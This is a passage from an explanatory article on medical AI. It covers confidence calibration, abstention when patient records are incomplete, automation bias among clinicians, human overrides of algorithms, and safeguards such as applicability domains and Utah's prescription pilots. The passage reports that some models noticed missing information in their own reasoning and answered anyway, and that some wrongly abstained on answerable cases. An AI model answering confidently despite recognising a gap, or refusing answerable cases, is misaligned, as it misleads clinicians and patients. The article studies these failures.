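The team tested SuffiCE with four language models on emergency admissions for abdominal disease, medical exam cases and general-knowledge questions that require linking several facts. In these tests, the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and success rate, and the AUROC is the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one. SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16. For Qwen3.5-9B on the exam cases, the Brier score fell from 0.268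 to 0.107 and the AUROC rose from 0.746 to 0.815.

Much of the improvement in the Brier score did not require the new method. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence to fit the success rates lowered the score from 0.268 to 0.134. Across all the tests, SuffiCE improved on rescaling by 5% to 28%. But rescaling leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so it cannot help a model pick out the cases it should decline. SuffiCE improved that order in every test. Training only on complete records worked less well, even with the same number of training steps, which supports the idea that models benefit from seeing the same case with different facts missing.

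The general-knowledge questions are the clearest sign that SuffiCE responds to the content of the evidence rather than its length. Some of these questions need three paragraphs, each leading to the next. Given only the first two, the model had a success rate of 0.06, but its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. The trained model's confidence rose only when the last paragraph was added.

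A separate model can estimate how likely a model is to answer correctly. Researchers trained Qwen models to predict how often a different model, Kimi K2.6, would answer correctly, without showing them Kimi's answers. The largest Qwen model's Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi trained to predict its own success. In principle, a hospital could therefore attach such an estimator to a system it cannot retrain.

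Even so, a better ranking does not make the remaining answers safe. When one of the models answered only the half of the exam cases in which it was most confident, training raised its accuracy from 65% to 74%, which still left about a quarter of those answers wrong. The team also chose in advance which evidence would be missing, turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and has not tested SuffiCE with real patients.

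### Knowledge, reasoning or incentive?

Lack of medical knowledge accounts for little of the failure. The models in ClinDet-Bench explained the scores correctly and applied them almost perfectly to complete records. In Afrasyab's test, the models answered at least 92 of the 100 original exam questions correctly.

Faulty reasoning explains more of these failures. The Apgar error came from not checking how much the missing item could add to the score, and step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5.2 considerably in ClinDet-Bench. But more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. Machcha and colleagues found that turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain, and larger reasoning budgets for Gemini 2.5 Flash did not solve it in Safe-Psych.

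A model can also recognize in its reasoning that information is missing and answer anyway, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the pancreatitis patient. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave models questions that lacked a necessary premise, then used another language model to check whether the written reasoning had identified the problem. Existing models abstained on only 19% to 41% of these questions. After ordinary training that rewarded abstention, one Qwen model identified the gap in 77.8% of questions but abstained on only 63.6%, so it identified the gap and still answered in at least 14% of questions.

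Training that rewarded answers and gave nothing for declining would be expected to produce this pattern, and Ravikumar found that incentive in common benchmarks. Gu and colleagues changed both the incentive and the order of the reasoning. Their method makes a model first state whether the question is answerable and stop if it is not. Training rewards the model for acting in line with that statement and for declining questions that lack a premise, and penalises it for declining answerable ones. Models trained this way abstained almost every time they had identified a gap.

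Incentives cannot be the whole explanation either. When models in Safe-Psych and ClinDet-Bench were allowed to abstain, they often did so in the wrong cases as well as the right ones. If they could already tell which records were insufficient and only lacked a reason to say so, they should have abstained only in the right cases. The models seem partly able to recognise insufficient records. Prompts make poor use of this ability, but targeted training can improve it.

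### An incomplete record and missing training data

Even a model that detected every gap in a patient's record might miss gaps in its training data. The invented hospital's formula uses only age, so the 95-year-old's record is complete. The lowest and highest possible risks are both 83%, so the determinability rule would not flag the case. No further test on this patient would supply the missing outcomes of other people that age.

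Finding a gap in a record requires knowing which facts the decision depends on. A clinical score or a textbook can list them, but no such list exists of the kinds of patient missing from the training data. Researchers can also easily produce incomplete records for training by deleting a biopsy result, for example, and observing how the model's answers change, but they cannot produce realistic records of an unknown disease.

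Under the training scheme of Gu and colleagues, when a question contains all the necessary facts, a model loses a point for declining to answer but none for answering wrongly. The scheme therefore teaches the model to decline when the question lacks information, but to guess when the model itself lacks the knowledge to answer.

SuffiCE combines two problems in one number, so a success rate of 0.2 may mean that the record lacks a biopsy or that the model knows too little about the disease. Adding evidence can help distinguish them. If confidence stays low when the record is complete, another test is unlikely to help, and the case may need a person with different knowledge.

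That inference relies on the confidence being accurate for the patient in question, and SuffiCE learns to estimate confidence from a sample of cases. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on a kind of case that its SuffiCE training had not included. Training on emergency admissions improved both the AUROC and the Brier score on exam cases, though by less than training on exam cases did. Training on exam cases raised the AUROC on emergency admissions from 0.689 to 0.746 but worsened the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.167. The model had answered about half of the exam cases correctly and about four-fifths of the emergency ones, so training on the harder exam cases may have made its confidence too low on emergency admissions. If so, using a threshold chosen on exam cases would have led to unnecessary tests for some emergency patients.

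## Do people catch the cases that models get wrong?

To catch a model's mistake, a person needs some sign that the answer is wrong and has to act on that sign despite the model's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how people with this bias act on a bad recommendation or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The paper also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a machine make a mistake start to ignore even its good advice.

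### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure automation bias by putting deliberate mistakes into a model's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases. Reading the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders who did not know which advice each physician had seen gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the group with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% in the group with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference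 was 14 percentage points.

The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second figure includes three cases with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. On that estimate, physicians given wrong advice still reached the right diagnosis in most cases, but they were wrong about four times as often as the first group. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled.

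Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy* describes the design, in which 457 clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Compared with no AI, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, according to a summary on the patient-safety site pslhub. At those rates, clinicians would gain from the advice on average only if fewer than about 28% of the predictions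 were biased in this way.

About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions. These showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations did not help the clinicians recover from being misled. To use an explanation as a reason to reject the advice, the clinicians had to recognise that the features were irrelevant.

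Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

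### Learning from outcomes

Staff who use a model for months might notice its mistakes from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people who reported working as doctors. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

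In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest.

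The physicians' own choices may explain part of this. A physician who followed the label and treated 89% of 30 patients left only about three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway, and so too few to correct the label. The rating of 69.5 is almost exactly the recovery rate among treated patients, as if the physicians had made no allowance for recovery without the drug.

This explanation fits the second experiment less well. In that experiment, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The other 118 physicians treated only 37% of the patients labelled barely sensitive, so a typical physician saw about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients in that group recover at similar rates. They still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for these patients and 68 for those labelled highly sensitive, when the correct answer was 0.

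Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI could have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, nobody told them whether the system had been validated, and doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons could justify the choice of whom to treat, but they are a weaker defence of the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes.

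In a trial with real patients, doctors evidently did not copy a chatbot's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors may have reasoned independently or ignored the chatbot, and the comparison did not measure whether they caught its errors.

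### Warnings about particular cases

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make physicians more careful with bad advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher on average than the other physicians, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

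The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it cannot show which one helped. Wang's study of 272 participants suggests that information about the particular case matters more. Showing people how a model had performed on similar past cases helped them use its advice, but stating its overall accuracy did not. An overall accuracy of 90% gives a doctor no reason to doubt one suggestion more than another.

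Planted errors may also be easier to flag than natural ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, so three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with it. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would then stay green.

### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real errors in a system used at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that summarises hundreds of items of administrative data in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

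The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros where the family had a history on record. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct. For each case, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the score the worker should have seen and compared it with the one the worker saw. Their data covered 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a free choice.

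The workers used more than the displayed score to decide which families to investigate. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. When the correct inputs would have made an investigation mandatory, the investigation rate stayed roughly the same even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers who visited the families mostly confirmed these choices. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

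The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked mandatory. Below the highest scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. This may be because workers can easily find a missing history in the records but have no similar clue that a score is too high.

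The researchers suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They had heard the call, could look up the family's correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The screen also showed the score without the inputs behind it. Seeing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they did not need to check the records themselves. The study analysed only past decisions, so it cannot separate these explanations.

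However, the fault was in the model's inputs, not in the coverage of its training data. A score counted as correct if it matched what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so the workers could make up for the errors without knowing more about child welfare than the model had learned. The result supports keeping people who can check the facts, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice when a case involves a kind of family missing from the training data.

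### Testing whether experts know something extra

A person can make more mistakes than a model and still have useful information that the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The score leaves out other facts, including whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse.

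The test starts by assuming that doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts. Formally, this means that the outcome Y and the doctor's decision Ŷ are independent given those facts, X.

1. The researchers pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two doctors' decisions, then count the errors across all the patients.
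3. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the assumption is true, the real decisions should contain about as many errors as the shuffled ones.

Suppose a doctor sees two identical-looking patients, admits the one who needs urgent treatment, and sends home the one who does not. Swapping the decisions would turn two correct choices into two errors. If doctors were only guessing, such swaps would reduce the number of errors as often as they increased it.

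The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A split of 42 to two is like getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, so the doctors were almost certainly using something besides the nine facts.

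Yet the doctors' decisions were no better overall than a simple rule. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who turned out to need it, but sent home only 24% of those who did not. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed it and sent home 33% of those who did not. The doctors had extra information, but they were also very cautious about sending patients home.

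One weakness of the test is that a doctor's decision may affect the outcome. The researchers counted urgent treatment in hospital as proof that a patient had needed admission, but a patient who is sent home cannot receive it. This problem is smaller because they also counted patients who returned within 30 days or died, and because a separate specialist usually decided on the treatment. Some of the 42 pairs could still reflect what happens to people once they are in hospital.

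### Eight algorithms and three radiologists

In a second paper, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turned the idea into a method for combining people and models. A program first sorts cases into groups within which no model in a chosen family can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Within each group, it then fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the person's answer. Alur and colleagues prove that in each group

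error using the person's answer ≤ error of any model in the family − 4C² + 2α.

Here error means the average squared error. C is the covariance between the person's answers and the outcomes, which measures how far they rise and fall together, and α is the limit on how much any model can still predict within the group. If the person's answers are unrelated to the outcomes, the formula gives them no weight.

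In one study, eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so none of them could separate the sick patients from the healthy ones in this group. The radiologists could do so to some extent. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in the group and still identified 84% of the sick ones.

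Letting a radiologist override the algorithms would have removed at most one error. The algorithms had labelled all 148 patients sick, and the published rates imply that 42 were healthy, so the algorithms made 42 errors. The first radiologist cleared 35 patients, of whom 18 were healthy and 17 were sick, so accepting those overrides would have left 41 errors. Accepting the second radiologist's overrides would have left 51, and the third's 41. When the answer is yes or no, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so a reviewer reduces the total only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong.

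The radiologists' opinions were still useful. Before any radiologist gave an opinion, a patient in this group had a 72% chance of atelectasis. If the first radiologist said "yes", the chance rose to 79%. If the radiologist said "no", it fell to 49%, which was low enough to justify another test but too high to send the patient home. It is uncertain how well these figures apply elsewhere, because the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share habits with the three being tested.

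The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the same image differently. In another study in the same paper, ordinary people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time and a model 72.2%, but the participants' guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that the model rated alike.

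### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Experts with useful information can still lose its benefit by overriding a model in the wrong cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. The judges saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and its recommendation to release or detain, which they could ignore. Across 37,855 cases, they detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

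Judges differ in how lenient they are, which makes it harder to compare them with the algorithm. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend, even if that judge is good at assessing risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

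Some of those 83 had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. Because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases showed how nearly all such defendants behave once released. The researchers estimated the rate for the whole group by extending the trend across lenient and strict judges.

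Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Of the 62 judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. These results largely fit the warning from Dawes, Faust and Meehl, since most judges saw exceptions that weren't there, although a few could recognise real ones.

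The better judges had about as much experience as the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent felony, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such fall.

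These judges usually made their decision from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to use anything they might learn from meeting the person. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but an emergency doctor who examines a patient can find out much more. The result may therefore underestimate what people could add in settings where they can investigate.

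Judges also have reasons to follow or ignore advice that are unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election, then returned to normal, while defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may change the risk to the judge of making a decision. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that later goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it.

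### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged well beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that across these experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate improvement. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

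Both results can be true at once. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, a model 90% of the time and the two together 85% of the time. Using the model raises the doctor's accuracy by 15 points, but the doctor's overrides leave the pair 5 points less accurate than the model alone. The child-welfare hotline figures are consistent with people doing better with a model than without one. After the model was introduced, workers investigated about the same share of calls, but the share of investigated families accepted for services rose from 18% to 21%.

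Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising the AI's mistakes. In high-stakes settings, this means that as models improve, the people reviewing them become less likely to improve the result on average.

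An average over all cases can still hide an important benefit, because a reviewer might slightly lower accuracy on routine cases but prevent a few disasters. A measure that counts every error equally would show this as a loss. The comparison is also with the better of the person or the model working alone, and a hospital may not know in advance which that is.

### Field trials and loss of skill

In most of these studies a person checks the model, but at Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, the model checks the clinician. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red marking a possible serious error. The clinician forms a view first and can ignore the signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.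 The project was run jointly with OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so a study needs a very large number of patients to detect harm prevented in a few of them. The trial shows that a model can catch some of people's errors in daily practice, but it provides much less evidence on how often the clinicians recognised a false alarm.

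Using AI for a long time may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors still did some examinations without AI. In these, they found at least one adenoma 22.4% of the time, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI.

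The colonoscopy study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it limits what we can conclude from the child-welfare study, whose workers learned their job before they had a model. Staff who have only ever worked with a score might not search the records as well when the score is wrong.

### When an override helps

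People did best where they could check a definite fact that the model had missed or been given incorrectly. The hotline workers could open a family's records, and the emergency doctors could ask about blood thinners. But having the facts was not enough by itself, since many clinicians in the experiments with planted errors followed the bad advice even though they also had a description of the patient.

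The order of events may explain part of the difference. The hotline workers had a caller's account to weigh against the score, and the Nairobi clinicians wrote down their own assessment before seeing the tool's comments on it. The physicians treating the invented disease saw the AI's label before they had formed a view. The studies also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the order matters, but it is a reason to test it directly.

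An override is also more likely to help when the model is weak and the reviewer has a good record on past overrides. A good record can't be assumed, because in the bail study the good judges looked much like the others until someone measured the results of their decisions.

None of these studies tested people mainly on cases outside a model's training range. The models' errors came from wrong advice planted by the researchers, faulty inputs or the ordinary limits of a model on familiar cases. A surgeon at the hypothetical hospital might well doubt the 83% risk for the 95-year-old, but a surgeon who has treated only younger patients has no better basis for a different figure. In that case, the most useful override may be to withhold the estimate rather than replace it.

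## Deploying models where mistakes are costly

A hospital can put safeguards in place before a model goes into use, rather than wait for a surgeon to doubt an estimate. It can decide which patients the model may assess, test the model on local records, and set the conditions for switching it off. A regulator or public agency can require the same safeguards from anyone who sells or runs a model. Chemical regulators have worked this way for about two decades.

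### A declared range of use

Nobody can test every chemical for toxicity, so regulators accept some predictions from quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models. Developers fit these models to compounds with known test results, then use them to predict the results for new compounds from their structure. In 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for using QSARs in regulation. One is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", meaning that the developer has to state in advance the limits of the range covered by the training data.

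A common way to find the edge is to measure how closely a new compound resembles the training compounds. A program lists the structural fragments in each molecule and computes

similarity = number of fragments in both molecules ÷ number of fragments in either.

If a new compound has 40 fragments, a training compound has 50 and they share 30, then they have 60 different fragments between them and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The developer might accept a prediction only if the new compound's average similarity to the five closest training compounds exceeds a cutoff, chosen by checking how quickly errors increase as similarity falls. The program can also list any fragments that no training compound contains, so the chemist can see what the data lack.

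Another measure, called leverage, works on numerical properties. With a single property and n training cases it is

leverage = (1 + (value − average)² ÷ variance) ÷ n.

A common rule rejects cases with more than three times the average leverage. Here the average is 2/n, so the cutoff is 6/n. Suppose the invented hospital's patients are spread evenly between ages 30 and 65. A 65-year-old has a leverage of 4/n, and a 95-year-old has 23/n. The rule would accept patients from about 25 to 70, though the hospital has no outcomes for anyone over 65. The factor of three is a convention, and nothing in the records justifies accepting patients between 65 and 70.

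Drug companies use applicability domains when they assess impurities. Manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in a medicine, and a few of these could damage DNA and cause cancer. Under ICH M7, an international guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators follow, a company may predict whether an impurity would cause mutations in bacteria instead of testing it in a laboratory. It must use two models, one built from expert rules and one fitted statistically. If both predictions are negative, the company can treat the impurity as an ordinary one.

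If the impurity lies outside one model's domain, a negative result from the other is not enough. The company needs an expert review or further evidence, such as the bacterial test itself. If an untested structure raises concern, the company can also keep a patient's lifelong intake of the impurity below 1.5 micrograms a day, a limit meant to hold the added cancer risk to about 1 in 100,000. When a model abstains in drug chemistry, the company therefore has a known and affordable next step, but a surgeon whose patient falls outside a model's range may not.

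It is harder to judge whether training data covers a new image or text than a new molecule, because images and text have no agreed list of fragments. Brightening an X-ray changes every pixel but not the diagnosis, while a small shadow that changes only a few pixels may be a tumour. One word in a written record can reverse the right answer, as in the altered surgeon riddle. Unfamiliarity scores computed inside a network miss differences that the network never learned to detect. Even in chemistry, two very similar molecules sometimes differ sharply in toxicity.

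A hospital can instead declare a range using criteria that staff can check without the model, such as patients' ages, the type of scanner, the ward and the reason for the test. The declaration should also define the outcome, since the developer of the Epic Sepsis Model and its outside testers counted sepsis differently. These criteria won't catch a new disease, but they would prevent the surgeon from being shown the 83% estimate for the 95-year-old.

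### How many local cases are enough?

A model that passes elsewhere still needs a test on the hospital's own patients. Suppose it makes no errors in n cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

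| Cases tested without an error | Error rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that is wrong about one patient in twenty would still get 60 cases in a row right almost 5% of the time. A single error in n cases raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so a model that makes one mistake in 300 cases could still have an error rate as high as 1.6%.

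The n in the formula counts only cases that could have revealed the error. To learn how often a model misses sepsis, a hospital needs patients who have sepsis. At the rate in the Michigan study, about 66 in every 1,000 stays, it would have to follow about 4,500 stays to find 300 cases. To find 300 in a group that makes up 5% of its patients, it would need about 91,000 stays, more than twice as many as the Michigan researchers had. Few hospitals can show a 1% error rate for every subgroup they care about, but they can publish the bound for each one, so that doctors know whether a good result rests on 300 patients or ten.

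The calculation also requires the test cases to be a random sample of those the model will be used on, with known correct answers. Sixty scans from ten patients don't count as sixty independent cases. The test set has no patients like the 95-year-old, so n is zero and the formula gives no bound. A hospital that wants to use the model on older patients can first run it on them with its predictions hidden from staff, until it has enough outcomes.

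Whether an upper bound on a model's error rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. If doctors get 10% of the same cases wrong, a model with an upper bound of 5% is probably an improvement. But if they get 1% wrong, 60 cases without an error are too few to show whether the model is better.

### Checking inputs and deciding when to stop

Some failures come from bad inputs, like the zeros that replaced family histories at the child-welfare hotline. A program can reject missing or impossible values, but a zero may look normal, so comparing the entry with a second source works better. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the company Doctronic plans to do this in a Utah pilot that renews prescriptions. The patient photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software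 matches the name to a verified identity. It then queries Surescripts, a prescription database. If the database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

Monitoring has to continue after a model tests well, because patients and equipment change. A hospital can compare incoming data and the number of alerts with past levels every day. At the hospital whose sepsis alarm failed during the pandemic, the 43% rise in alerts was visible well before anyone could have completed a study of outcomes.

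Outcomes take longer to observe, and chance makes them noisy. Suppose a model predicts a complication risk of about 23% for each of 200 patients a month. The hospital should expect 46 complications, with a standard deviation of 6. If it investigates whenever there are 58 or more, chance alone will set off an investigation in roughly 3% of months, or about once every three years. If the true risk rises to 30%, the hospital will investigate in about two months out of three. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but waste more staff time on false alarms.

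Acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes used to evaluate it. When surgeons take extra care with patients the model rates as high-risk, fewer of those patients have complications, so the model appears to overestimate risk. The same effect could mask a real increase in risk. Staff therefore need to record what they did in response to each prediction, along with what happened to the patient.

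Before launch, the hospital should write down the conditions for switching the model off and who has the authority to do it. A surprising monthly count justifies an investigation. A serious injury traced to the model, a broken data feed or an untested new version from the supplier justifies switching it off before investigating. In Utah, the state or the company can end the renewal agreement at any time and for any reason. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, records that the state has also used a milder remedy by removing one drug from the permitted list. Switching the model off is safe only if staff can still do the work unaided, and the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres casts some doubt on that.

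### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone unusually far in letting software make medical decisions. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive particular rules so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, covers 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. It allows renewals of 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and the software may not change a dose or start a new treatment.

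Utah has since approved pilots by other companies. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that its AI system had permission to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system covers only creams and other topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) includes the company's description of the pilot's stages.

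| | Renewals (Doctronic) | First acne prescriptions (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients | Two doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Stage 2 | Doctor reviews each renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | Doctor reviews each case afterwards for up to 500 patients |
| Stage 3 | Doctors review 5% to 10% each month | Doctors review 10% each month, and every escalation or side effect |
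| Condition for moving on | Evidence of consistent safety; the contract lists measures but no target figures | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the acne pilot slightly differently, with one doctor approving each prescription in the first stage and daily reviews in the second.

Nolla's targets are specific, but they rest on small samples. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and another 500 patients without one would lower that bound to 0.5%. With agreement in 95 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin and there are no errors in their cases, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%, and models trained mostly on light skin have done worse on patients with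 dark skin. Acne treatments rarely cause serious harm, so these bounds are easier to accept than they would be for a heart drug.

In the third stage, the system handles most renewals alone. If doctors check 10% of renewals at random, a single dangerous one has a 90% chance of going unreviewed. Sampling can estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but for most patients a doctor's review comes too late or not at all.

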